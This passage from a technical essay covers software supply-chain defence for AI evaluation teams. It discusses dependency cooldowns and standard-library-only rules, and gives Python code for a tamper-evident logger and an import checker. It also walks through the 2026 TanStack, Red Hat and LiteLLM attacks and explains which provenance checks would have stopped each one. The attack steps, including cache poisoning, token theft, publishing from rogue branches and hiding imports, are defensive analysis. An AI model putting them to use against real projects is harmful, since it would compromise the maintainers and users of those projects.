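Some companies that sell scanning recommend waiting, so commercial interest doesn't settle the question. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) advises waiting a week, but warns that patient attackers may learn to delay their payloads. It also reports that half the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

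A team with a mirror can both wait and inspect. The mirror holds each new release for a week, then admits it automatically unless a scanner or a public malware report has flagged it. Security fixes can't wait that long, so they lose the protection of the delay and are the releases most worth a reviewer's time. The reviewer can start with the diff from the previous version, which is often short for a genuine fix.

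## The case for using the standard library alone

A team doesn't have to verify, inspect or wait for a package it doesn't use. Some developers therefore start with only the language and its standard library, and add a package only when somebody can justify it. Under a standard-library-only baseline, Python code imports only the project's own modules and those that ship with the language, unless the team has granted an exception and recorded it in the ledger.

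If the team uses only the standard library by default, a package stays out until somebody makes a case for it, whereas normally it gets in unless somebody objects. The rule also gives the team a baseline. If our researcher first writes a plain forty-line version of what she needs, she can measure what a package would add. If the package does no better than her version, she has no reason to admit it.

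### "A little copying"

Cox (2019), who helped design how the Go language handles dependencies, argued in *Our Software Dependency Problem* that installers have made it too easy to add a package. When programmers had to download and install every library by hand, only large libraries were worth the trouble. Installers removed that effort, so people began to publish and use tiny packages. The npm package escape-string-regexp, for example, is a single eight-line function. In January 2019, almost a thousand npm packages listed it as a dependency, and 30 per cent of the 750,000 packages on the registry depended on it at least indirectly.

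Cox also pointed out that the old reasons for trusting other people's code no longer fit the way programs are built. Companies used to buy software from known suppliers, often under contract, and the early open-source libraries had built their reputations over years. A program that uses hundreds of small packages by strangers can't rely on either.

He suggested judging a dependency by its expected cost, which is the sum of each bad outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. For a hobby project the costs are close to zero, so the probabilities hardly matter. The costs are high for code that holds API keys or produces published scores, so even an unlikely attack is worth some effort to avoid.

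Cox once helped replace an entire library rather than depend on it. In 2006 he and Jeff Dean were building Google Code Search, which let people search public source code for text patterns. They planned to use PCRE, a popular pattern-matching library, until Google's security team told them about its history of memory errors. In one basic test, PCRE's search tool was also 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. They considered running PCRE's parser in a sandbox, but decided to write their own parser and eventually replaced the rest too, producing RE2, which Google released as open source. Few teams could write a replacement of that quality, so for most people Cox's advice about small needs is more useful. He recommends copying the few lines needed, keeping the copyright notice, and accepting responsibility for maintaining them.

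Go programmers have a proverb, "A little copying is better than a little dependency." Valsorda (2022) wrote in *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks*, on the official Go blog, that however good the tools are, "the strongest mitigation will always be a small dependency tree". He credited Go's rich standard library, which covers web requests, encrypted connections and JSON, with helping to keep that tree small. Python's standard library also covers all three.

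Python programmers benefit more from a small dependency tree than Go programmers do. Go's developers designed its tools so that fetching and building a package never runs the package's code, and a module that contributes no code to a particular build can't affect it. In Python, a package that nobody imports can still run code during installation or at startup.

### Projects with a written policy

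TigerBeetle, a financial transactions database written in Zig, has a "zero dependencies" policy that exempts only Zig's own tools. *NIH Is Far Cheaper Than The Wrong Dependency* (NIH stands for "not invented here") quotes the policy's reasoning that dependencies "inevitably lead to supply chain attacks", which is too strong because most packages are never attacked. TigerBeetle's developers also cite slower installation and risks to safety and performance, and argue that these problems multiply in software that other systems build on.

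TigerBeetle (2025) described how it made one of its exceptions to the policy. Its documentation website used Docusaurus, which brought in so many JavaScript packages that the lock file failed the project's automatic check for large files. The developers looked at a replacement written in Zig, but it used a slightly different form of Markdown, the plain-text format of their pages. They concluded that parsing Markdown was the only hard part and that they could script the rest themselves, so they made an exception for Pandoc, a document converter by the editor of a leading Markdown specification.

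Their build downloads Pandoc as a single executable and checks it against a recorded hash. Zig computes the hash from the unpacked contents, so the same files in a different archive would still pass. The hash ensures that everyone gets the same Pandoc, but Pandoc is built from many third-party libraries, which are harder to see inside a single file. The exception is still much easier to manage than Docusaurus was, because the team has only one program to update, with a separate download and hash for each operating system.

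The policy is also looser outside the database itself. TigerBeetle offers client libraries for other languages, which developers build with npm, Maven and other outside tools, according to a 2024 copy of its developer instructions. SpacetimeDB, another database project, includes this distinction in its written rules. Its *Deep Database Style*, inspired by TigerBeetle's guide, applies in full to a "deep core" that stores, logs and replicates data. Developers may relax its principles elsewhere, such as in the command-line program.

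Somebody still has to decide which exceptions to allow. *NIH Is Far Cheaper Than The Wrong Dependency* proposes five criteria: how widely available a dependency is, how stable it is, how much work it does behind its interface, how pleasant it is to use, and how rarely its users have to think about what lies underneath. The amount of work is the most useful criterion. Opening a file, for example, takes one call to the operating system, which hides hundreds of thousands of lines of kernel code that nobody wants to rewrite. By this criterion, torch is a much better candidate for an exception than escape-string-regexp, which does very little. For safety-relevant code, I would add the number of people who can publish a new version, since an attacker could steal any of their accounts.

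### An evaluation logger in forty lines

Suppose our researcher wants to ask a commercial model 600 false-belief questions and keep a record that nobody can change without detection. Python's standard library has what she needs: `urllib` for web requests, `json` for the data, `hashlib` for hashes and `sqlite3` for storage.

```python
import hashlib
import json
import sqlite3
import urllib.request

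def ask(url, key, payload):
    request = urllib.request.Request(
        url,
        data=json.dumps(payload).encode("utf-8"),
        headers={"Content-Type": "application/json"},
    )
    request.add_unredirected_header("Authorization", "Bearer " + key)
    with urllib.request.urlopen(request, timeout=60) as response:
        return json.load(response)

def open_log(path):
    db = sqlite3.connect(path)
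    db.execute("CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS log "
               "(id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, record TEXT, head TEXT)")
    return db

def append(db, record):
    text = json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True)
    with db:
        db.execute("BEGIN IMMEDIATE")
        last = db.execute(
            "SELECT head FROM log ORDER BY id DESC LIMIT 1").fetchone()
        previous = last[0] if last else "0" * 64
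        head = hashlib.sha256((previous + text).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
        db.execute("INSERT INTO log (record, head) VALUES (?, ?)",
                   (text, head))
    return head
```

The function `ask` sends a question to the provider and returns the reply. `append` takes a record, such as a question with its reply and score, and turns it into text. It then hashes that text together with the previous hash and stores the text and the new hash. This is the hash chain described earlier for the admission ledger, so she should send the newest hash to a colleague at the end of each run.

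Suppose a colleague proposes httpx because it can send many requests at once. If each reply takes two seconds, the plain version takes 20 minutes to ask 600 questions. But the standard library's `concurrent.futures` module can run ten calls to `ask` at once, which cuts this to about two minutes if the provider allows it. The colleague would need a better argument, such as a feature the researcher would otherwise have to write herself. He should also list the packages httpx depends on, because the team would be admitting those too.

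The case for admitting Inspect is much stronger, because it comes with tools for running agents, a log viewer and hundreds of ready-made evaluations. Rewriting all that to avoid 41 direct dependencies wouldn't be worthwhile. The plain version is still worth keeping after the team admits Inspect. The researcher can save the model's replies, grade them once with Inspect and once with a simple scorer in a separate process, and check every reply where the grades differ. This could expose a hostile package that had replaced Inspect's scorer, as in the earlier example, because the package couldn't reach the second scorer.

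When a team does admit a package, Cox also recommends writing a thin interface with only the functions the team needs and calling the package through it. This let him and Dean test several pattern-matching libraries for Code Search without changing the rest of the program. If the researcher's scripts call only `ask`, she can switch between `urllib` and httpx by changing one function.

### Checking the imports

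Python has a built-in list of its standard modules, `sys.stdlib_module_names`, so a short script can enforce the rule:

```python
import ast
import sys
from pathlib import Path

ALLOWED = {"evallog"}    # our own modules and granted exceptions

def outside_imports(path):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(Path(path).read_bytes())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [item.name for item in node.names]
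        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            names = [node.module]
        else:
            continue
        found.update(name.split(".")[0] for name in names)
    return found - sys.stdlib_module_names - ALLOWED
```

The script parses each file without running it, collects the first part of every imported name, and removes the names on the two lists. For a file that contains `import numpy.linalg`, the script returns `numpy`, and the gate can reject the change. The script skips relative imports, which refer to the project's own package. The team should run the script with the Python version that will run the code, because the list of standard modules changes between versions.

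This check catches lazy imports because the import statement is still in the file. A check that starts the program and looks at which modules Python has loaded so far could miss them.

For each exception in `ALLOWED`, the team has to approve the package's PyPI name, because that name determines whose code gets installed. The name in the import statement may be different, as with PyYAML, which programmers import as `yaml`.

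The check reads only import statements, and Python has other ways to import a module:

```python
import importlib
client = importlib.import_module("ht" + "tpx")
```

The check reports nothing here, because `importlib` is a standard module and the full name "httpx" never appears in the file. A program can also import through the built-in `__import__` function, run a string as code with `exec`, or start a second Python process. In a core of a few hundred lines, the team can ban these functions or review every use. Catching all the variants automatically would be hard, so the check is mainly useful against carelessness, not against somebody determined to hide an import.

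The check can also miss an outside file that has the same name as a standard module. When Python runs a script, it normally looks for modules in the script's own directory first. If somebody puts a file called `json.py` there, `import json` loads that file instead of the standard module, and the check passes because `json` is on the list.

### A clean interpreter

Even a script that imports only standard modules may load outside code, because Python can run startup files from packages installed months earlier. Running the script in an environment with no outside packages prevents these hidden imports.

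Two options seem meant for limiting a program to the standard library. `-I` starts Python in "isolated mode" and, according to Python's *Command line and environment*, also turns on `-E`, `-P` and `-s`. These make Python ignore its environment variables and leave both the script's directory and the user's personal package directory off the search path. But `-I` doesn't turn on `-S`, which stops Python from loading the `site` module at startup, so Python still runs the startup files in its main package directory and imports `sitecustomize`.

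`-S` alone is also incomplete, because the script's directory and the directories in `PYTHONPATH` stay on the search path. The table combines the Python documentation's rules for both options with its rules for `site`.

| What could affect the script | Plain `python` | `-I` | `-S` | `-I -S` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.pth` and `.start` files in the main package directory | Active | Active | Off | Off |
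| `.pth` and `.start` files in the user's package directory | Active | Off | Off | Off |
| `sitecustomize` | Active | Active | Off | Off |
| `usercustomize` | Active | Off | Off | Off |
| Modules in `PYTHONPATH` directories | Active | Off | Active | Off |
| A stray `json.py` beside the script | Active | Off | Active | Off |

The litellm malware of March 2026 would have run even under `python -I` if somebody had installed it in the main package directory. The researcher should therefore start her logger with `python -I -S evallog.py`. The logger needs no installed packages, so losing access to them doesn't matter. But `-I` also hides neighbouring modules, so she has to keep the logger in one file or set the search path explicitly.

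Some useful tools stop working under `-S`. In the discussion of Warsaw's startup-file proposal, the developer of Coverage.py said the tool uses a `.pth` file to measure which lines run in a program's subprocesses. A team that tests its core with `-S` must start that measurement another way.

Code can also undo `-S` by importing `site` and calling `site.main()`, which restores the package directories and runs their startup files. The import check would allow this because `site` is a standard module. The most reliable setup is a separate Python installation with no added packages, preferably in a container, with the two options as an extra precaution. No startup option can stop an attacker who already controls the user's account from replacing the script or Python itself.

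### Where the rule stops

A standard-library-only rule can't cover the model itself. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, which take minutes in plain Python and a fraction of a second in numpy. A language model needs far more than that for a single reply, so anyone who runs one needs torch or something like it. Using a graphics processor also requires outside software.

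The rule therefore suits a small trusted core, meaning the code that holds the keys, writes the log, checks hashes or decides whether to block a model's action. The core has to run in its own process, and preferably under its own user account, because any module in a shared process can replace the core's functions. Cox describes the same idea in Google's Chrome browser, which launched in 2008 with each extension in its own sandboxed process. For a local model, one process would load torch and produce replies, and the core would record and score them in another. A compromised torch could still send false replies, and the core would record them as received.

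The two processes also have to communicate safely. Python's `multiprocessing` module passes objects between processes as pickles, which can run code when the receiver loads them. A compromised torch process could use this to take over the core. Sending JSON text through an ordinary pipe avoids the problem. The team should therefore ban `pickle` from the core, even though it's a standard module, along with `multiprocessing` queues and `shelve`, which rely on it.

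Code that uses only the standard library still depends on Python, which changes between versions. Version 3.15 made UTF-8 the default text encoding on every system, according to the Python documentation. When a program doesn't specify an encoding, older versions write "é" as one byte on some Windows machines, while 3.15 writes two. A logger that saved text this way and hashed the file would get a different hash for the same text after the upgrade, which somebody might mistake for tampering. The logger above specifies UTF-8 for this reason. New versions can also remove standard modules. Version 3.15 deprecates `profile`, and 3.17 will remove it.

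Much of the standard library is also an interface to other people's code. `sqlite3` uses the SQLite database library, and encrypted connections through `urllib` rely on OpenSSL. Below these are the operating system and the hardware. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes a 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system, which raised the possibility of a backdoor in an innocent-looking system call. A particular, very unlikely input would have let a program read or change any part of the kernel's memory, and no rule about imports would protect against such a backdoor.

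Standard modules have had serious flaws too. In Python versions before 3.11.4, an error in `urllib.parse` could let a web address that began with blank characters get past a program's list of blocked addresses (CVE-2023-24329). Some older versions of `hashlib` included a faulty implementation of SHA-3, a hash function that the logger doesn't use (CVE-2022-37454). Python's developers had copied the faulty code from the SHA-3 designers' reference implementation. Python's security releases fix such problems, so a team that uses no outside packages still has to install updates.

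### Does the risk disappear or move?

Supporters of the rule count dependencies because each one adds a chance of attack. If each package had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of delivering malware to a team (an invented figure), then five packages would give a yearly risk of about 0.5 per cent, and 200 packages about 18 per cent. The formula is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for one package and n is the number of packages.

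Real dependency trees are large enough for this to matter. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The registry has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are dated, but the pattern is still familiar. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* describes a program with 20 direct and 161 indirect dependencies. Its author compares this with trust between people, which fades quickly from a friend to a friend of a friend, whereas a program gives its most distant dependency the same access as its nearest.

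The formula wrongly assumes that attacks on different packages are independent. Someone who steals one maintainer's credentials may be able to publish new versions of all that person's packages, so 79 packages from 39 people carry less risk than 79 from 79 people. Attackers also prefer popular packages, so a dependency tree of five packages that includes litellm may be riskier than one of thirty obscure packages.

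Counting dependencies works even less well for accidental vulnerabilities. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) examined Java packages in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem*. About a third of the packages counted as vulnerable only if their indirect dependencies were included. But when they traced the function calls, fewer than 1 per cent of packages could reach the vulnerable code. Most of a package's flaws therefore never affect the programs that include it. Malware, at least in Python, can run at installation or startup even if the program never calls it, so removing an unused package does more against attacks than against accidental vulnerabilities.

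Critics of the rule reply that the replacement code has bugs too, and that fewer people are looking for them. The logger shows how easily such bugs arise. Without the line `BEGIN IMMEDIATE`, it would pass every single-process test, but two processes could read the same last hash before either wrote its record. The chain would then fork, and the log would look as if somebody had tampered with it.

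The API key is also easy to mishandle. If the researcher had put it among the ordinary headers, as most people would at first, `urllib` could send it to another site when the provider's server redirected the request there. The method `add_unredirected_header` prevents this, but the programmer has to know it exists. httpx doesn't follow redirects by default, so its users would avoid this leak even if they didn't know about the risk.

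Even specialists make such errors in code they write themselves. TigerBeetle manages its own memory cache and can write to a disk without a file system, because its developers want as little software as possible between the database and the disk. They test this code unusually hard. Jepsen, which tests databases professionally, still reported seven crashes in clients and servers in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025), along with two errors in results, one of which left out some answers to queries with several conditions. That is a good result for a young database.

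Coding assistants make it much easier to replace a package, but this strengthens the case for the rule only if the code they write is sound. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write 392 small web services and then attacked the ones that worked. On average, they could exploit about half of each model's working programs. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Web services also accept requests from strangers, which gives attackers more opportunities than a logger does. Still, the result is a good reason to review generated code as carefully as a stranger's package, and that review uses some of the time the assistant saved.

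Nobody seems to have directly compared using outside packages with using the standard library alone. A fair test would have similar teams build the same program both ways, then follow both versions for several years and count attacks, bugs and hours of maintenance. Existing studies measure either the risk of dependencies or the flaws in new code, and their figures can't be compared because they don't share a unit.

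From the available evidence, I think removing a dependency usually replaces a small chance of deliberate attack with a larger chance of an ordinary mistake. This makes sense for the logger. A malicious release of an HTTP package could send every key on the machine to an attacker within seconds, whereas a mistake in `ask` would do harm only if a particular server misbehaved. The code is also short enough to review in an afternoon. Removing the dependency is a bad choice for encryption or for a parser that reads hostile files, because mistakes there are easy to make, hard to notice and useful to attackers.

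### Copies don't receive fixes

Vendoring means copying a dependency's source into one's own repository and maintaining it there. It falls between using a package and writing a replacement, because someone else wrote the code but the copy changes only when the team changes it. An attacker who publishes a malicious version on PyPI can't alter the copy.

A lock file with hashes already provides most of that protection. In 2018 an attacker gained control of event-stream, an npm package, to steal Bitcoin from users of an app that relied on it. According to Cox, recorded hashes prevented the attacker from quietly changing version 3.3.5, so the attacker had to publish 3.3.6 and wait for people to upgrade. The new version added a dependency on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained the malicious code. A team with a vendored copy of 3.3.5 would have been safe, and so would a team whose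 lock file still specified that version. Vendoring reduces risk further only if the team copies just a small part of the package, since a complete copy has all the same flaws.

Copied code no longer gets fixes automatically. Update services such as Dependabot scan lock files and similar lists for package names and versions, so they will normally miss a function that somebody pasted into `utils.py` two years ago. When the original project announces a vulnerability, nobody warns the team that it has the same code.

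The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax shows how much harm one overlooked copy of a package can do. The developers of Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, released a fix on 7 March. Equifax received an official warning the next day and scanned its systems on 9 and 15 March, but both scans missed a group of public servers. Attackers found them in May and stole personal data about 148 million people. Equifax was using an ordinary package, so it at least had a name to search for, which a team with unlabelled copies would lack.

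A team that vendors code should record each copy in a ledger, with the original package's name, its version or commit, and a hash of the copied files. Pip lists its vendored packages and their versions in a plain text file in its source. A script can check such a list against OSV's vulnerability database every day. Somebody still has to apply each fix by hand, which is quick for a forty-line function but slow and difficult for a package the team has been modifying for three years.

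## Does valid provenance show that a release is safe?

Most teams can't rewrite torch or maintain their own copy of it, so they have to keep deciding whether to trust new releases of packages like it. A valid attestation from the project's own workflow is not enough to show that a release is safe. In May and June 2026, attackers published malicious npm packages that had such attestations, and in October LiteLLM's newly hardened pipeline signed and published malware.

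### TanStack, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The malware was a worm that spread to more than 170 npm packages, including some from Mistral and the automation company UiPath. According to LiteLLM, the same campaign produced the malicious mistralai 2.4.6 on PyPI.

The attackers didn't have to steal a publishing token beforehand. As SLSA reconstructs it, the attack went like this:

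1. The attackers copied a TanStack repository and opened a pull request from their copy. This started a workflow called `bundle-size.yml`, which used a trigger named `pull_request_target`. Jobs started this way have the main repository's permissions. The workflow also ran code from the pull request, so strangers' code was now running with those permissions.
2. That code put altered files into the build cache, under the label that the release workflow would later look up.
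3. The release workflow, `release.yml`, ran and restored the altered files. GitHub let the two workflows share a cache even though different triggers had started them.
4. The release workflow had permission to request an identity token for publishing. The attackers' code found this token in the memory of the machine that ran the job.
5. The code used the token to sign the malicious packages and publish them to npm. It skipped the workflow's own publishing step and the conditions attached to that step.

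The attestations correctly listed the builder as a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository as TanStack/router and the workflow as `release.yml` on the main branch. If our researcher had checked the hash, the signature, the signer's identity and the source repository, the malicious packages would have passed all four checks.

The one public sign of trouble was that both workflow runs that published malware failed. A test in the release workflow caught a problem, but by then the packages were on npm. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. However, ordinary verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, and more careful attackers could have made sure the tests passed.

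### The dispute over Level 3

The SLSA project said that the packages in the attack had valid attestations, but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. It was responding to several reports that described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". If the attestations had been Level 3, the attack would have counted against SLSA, because that level is supposed to keep builds from interfering with each other.

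SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its published requirements support its position here. TanStack's pipeline let builds share a cache and let build steps access the signing identity, and Level 3 prohibits both. A valid signature looks the same at Level 3 and at lower levels, so the levels are easy to confuse. Anyone checking the attestation has to know how well the listed builder isolates its builds.

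A gate that required Level 3 would have blocked all 84 malicious versions. It would also have blocked TanStack's genuine releases from the same pipeline, so a team that used TanStack would have had to exempt it from the rule.

GitHub has since restricted how less trusted workflows can change a cache that other workflows use. This closes the route the attackers took, but not every GitHub build meets Level 3, because a publishing job can still expose its identity token to other code in the same job.

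By SLSA's own account, its levels don't assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe or its permissions too broad, so TanStack's original mistake with `pull_request_target` was outside their scope. An attacker can use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials without tampering with the build. Level 3 also can't show that the source code isn't malicious, that it has no known vulnerabilities or that nobody has compromised its dependencies.

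### The branch that nobody checked

On 1 June, three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services. These versions also had valid provenance, but this time a consumer could have used it to refuse them.

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how the attackers used a maintainer's GitHub account, probably with a credential stolen from the maintainer's computer. They couldn't push to the main branch because every change to it needed a review, so they created new branches, each with a workflow file that had the same name as the project's release workflow. Pushing a branch started the workflow, which published the malware, and one of the branches existed for about a second.

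npm accepted the releases because it doesn't check the branch. In GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), the settings for a GitHub publisher are the owner, the repository, the workflow's filename and the name of an environment. An environment is a GitHub feature that can limit a job to certain branches, but using one is optional. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat's project hadn't required one, since publishing from arbitrary branches worked. PyPI's settings have the same gap.

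The provenance did include the branch. For version 3.6.1 of the package `types`, it was `refs/heads/oidc-61fff775`, which doesn't look like anybody's release branch. A gate could have refused the package with a check like this:

```python
import re

RELEASE_REF = r"refs/heads/main|refs/tags/v\d+(\.\d+)*"

def from_release_ref(ref):
    return re.fullmatch(RELEASE_REF, ref) is not None
```

The function accepts the main branch and version tags such as `v4.0.1`, and rejects everything else. It wouldn't raise an alarm at every new tag, unlike the strict rule in Santos-Grueiro's study. A team has to adjust the pattern to each project's naming conventions, and an attacker who can create a tag called `v3.6.2` can still get past it. The check would not have caught TanStack's malicious releases, which came from a workflow on the main branch.

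Red Hat's maintainers could also have used npm's staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the automated attack. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers must now wait for a malware scan to finish before they approve a staged release. But staging is optional too, and people who install a package can't turn it on.

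### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM's developers made their releases much harder to hijack after the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, and the project adopted Trusted Publishing. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, by October releases went through a private repository, and the project signed its Docker images and no longer let anyone move their tags. Each release also needed approval from an account that worked only on one device in the company's office.

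Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the October attack to 27 May, when a configuration file was committed to a public repository by mistake. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The developers soon noticed, overwrote the commit and recorded that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

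On 10 October, the attackers used that key to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and the company had given them one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation. Nobody had limited what the token could do. GitHub also treats such tokens as having passed two-factor authentication, so it didn't require a second factor when the attackers made sensitive changes.

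The attackers used the owner's token to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows collected any secrets that the automated jobs could read, including the GitHub tokens of two more engineers.

The attackers then tried to change the release repository so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. They couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed it anyway.

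Normally, a release also needed approval from the office device. Earlier the same week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish bug fixes more often. The attackers started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attackers could have removed the rule themselves with the owner's token, and believe the attackers used separate accounts to leave less conspicuous logs. Relaxing the rule therefore made the attack less conspicuous, but keeping the original rule would probably not have prevented it.

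Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI on 21 October. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware used Python's startup files, as litellm 1.82.8 did in March.

### Which record showed the false repository

In its release notes, copied in NewReleases' *pypi litellm 1.92.1*, LiteLLM told users to verify each Docker image with cosign, Sigstore's image-signing tool, and the same public key for every release. This check doesn't show which repository the code came from. LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so the release would presumably have passed the check.

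LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October. In November it switched to signing with short-lived certificates, but in a similar attack the certificates would again identify LiteLLM's own workflow as the signer.

The container image's build records listed the false repository, Berri-AI/litellm, as the source, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A gate that required an exact match with `BerriAI/litellm` would have refused the image, though a person could easily miss the hyphen. Help Net Security doesn't report whether the records were signed. If they weren't, the attackers could have written the real name there, since they controlled the workflow.

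Help Net Security doesn't report what any attestation for the Python package on PyPI contained. LiteLLM's release workflow ran in the company's own release repository and fetched the code from Berri-AI. GitHub attests to the repository in which a workflow runs, but not to everything the workflow downloads. If version 1.107.0 had an attestation, it therefore probably listed LiteLLM's genuine release workflow, and a consumer who checked for that workflow would have accepted the malware.

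So a consumer's policy could have refused the Docker image by checking the source in the build records, but probably could not have refused the Python package on its attestation alone. Comparing the contents of either one with the project's public source would have worked. IT-Administrator reports that the official source tag for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, and lists files that indicate an infection, including `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py`. Either file should be enough to stop an installation if it is in the package but not in the source.

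With an owner's token, the attackers could have put the malware in BerriAI/litellm itself. The build records would then have shown the right repository and the package would have matched its source, making the attack harder to detect with those checks. But the malicious change would have been public, and one of the project's many users might have noticed it.

### Releases from outside the pipeline

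In March, the attackers had only LiteLLM's PyPI token, so they uploaded their files directly. In *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next*, Hopper (2026) noticed on the day of the attack that the new PyPI versions had no matching release on GitHub, and took this as a sign of a stolen account or token. The missing attestation did not suggest a theft, because LiteLLM's earlier releases had no attestations either.

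Evidence of origin could have helped with axios, the JavaScript package whose maintainer fell for social engineering in the same month. Santos-Grueiro's results imply that pnpm's optional rule would have rejected the malicious version 0.30.4, because other axios releases had stronger evidence of origin. The attacker controlled the maintainer's npm account and so could publish a release, but could not make it look as if it came from the usual workflow.

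Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), which draws a more pessimistic lesson from axios, correctly argues that Trusted Publishing doesn't stop anyone from deceiving a maintainer. Requiring provenance still gives consumers some protection, because an attacker then has to get into the project's GitHub repository as well as its registry account.

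The attacks on Red Hat and LiteLLM suggest that this extra step is fairly small. BoostSecurity quotes the researcher Adnan Khan as saying that Trusted Publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let programs act for a GitHub user. The two attacks on LiteLLM fit his description well, since the attackers needed a PyPI token in March and GitHub tokens in October. But he overstates the point slightly, because an attacker who works through GitHub has to push a branch or run a workflow, and both leave traces that a direct upload to the registry does not.

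### When a repository's name changes hands

In October 2026, Bloom Security published research on a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing that it called SlugFest. npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives it. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

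In the likely attack, a maintainer has renamed her GitHub account but left the old name in her npm settings. If a stranger can register the old name, he can create a repository and a workflow file with the expected names. GitHub will correctly confirm that the workflow ran in that repository, and he can then publish her package on npm without stealing anything.

GitHub's 2025 description of the feature supports the main claim, because the owner, repository, workflow and environment it lists are all names. GitHub's September 2026 announcement still describes the settings in terms of a repository, a workflow and an environment. Both appeared before the fix, so they can't confirm how many packages were vulnerable or what the fix changed. Those details come from Bloom's research, which Adebayo relayed in a contributed article.

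A consumer who compares only names can miss that a different repository has taken over an old name. Sigstore's certificates also have fields for GitHub's permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. A team that records these numbers in its lock file or ledger when it first admits a package can detect such a change.

### Which attacks each check stops

Rebuilding a release from source protects against some attacks that checking an attestation can't. According to SLSA, a team can also install packages from an independent rebuilder, because a poisoned cache at the original project can't affect the rebuilder's machines.

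A rebuild should start from the project's official release tag or a protected branch. In the Red Hat attack, the commit in the provenance was the attackers' own, so rebuilding from it might have reproduced the malware.

Each check in the table is a rule that the gate enforces for every new release of a package. "LiteLLM in October" means the Python package, and its entries assume that it had an attestation from LiteLLM's own workflow.

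| Check | Attacks it would have stopped | Attacks it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Some valid signature is present | Direct uploads with a stolen token or account, such as axios, if the project normally signs | TanStack; Red Hat; LiteLLM in October; any impostor who signs his own package |
| The repository and workflow are the expected ones | The same uploads, and impostors who sign from their own repository | TanStack; Red Hat; LiteLLM in October |
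| The branch or tag is also one used for releases | Red Hat, in addition to the above | TanStack; LiteLLM in October |
| An isolated (Level 3) builder made the release | TanStack | Malicious source, including a source swapped as at LiteLLM |
| An independent rebuild from the official source matches | TanStack; Red Hat; LiteLLM in March and October | Malicious code in the official source, as perhaps with xinference |

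The review records in SLSA's Source Track could help with the gap in the last row. At LiteLLM, the attackers had to switch off the release repository's restrictions, and a record of that would have been a strong warning. Few teams have time to check this much evidence for every dependency, so SLSA also has a format that lets a verifier they trust check it and publish one signed summary for each package.

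A script can check an attestation's repository, workflow and branch against a list in seconds, so teams have little reason to accept a bare signature when an attestation is available. Rebuilding is slower and, as Dietrich and colleagues found, often fails. A team that can't rebuild a release can still unzip it and compare its list of files with the official source, which would probably have revealed `cook.pth`.

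## How fast are malicious releases found, and what does waiting cost?

A cooldown takes almost no work, unlike comparing every release of a package with its source. But it protects a team only if somebody finds the malware and the registry withdraws it before the delay ends. In the best-known attacks of 2025 and 2026, finding and withdrawing the malware took a few hours.

### Hours, when the package is popular

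According to PyPI, the malicious litellm versions of March 2026 were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded over 119,000 times. PyPI's figure is more credible than the 40 minutes given by LiteLLM and some reports, because the shorter time doesn't fit the download count. People normally install litellm about 1,700 times a minute, or some 68,000 times in 40 minutes, which is far fewer than the downloads of the malicious versions alone. At the same rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46 per cent of that. PyPI used roughly this method to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned.

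Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since an automated job may install the same package fifty times a day. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked the data to 2,488 corporate domains.

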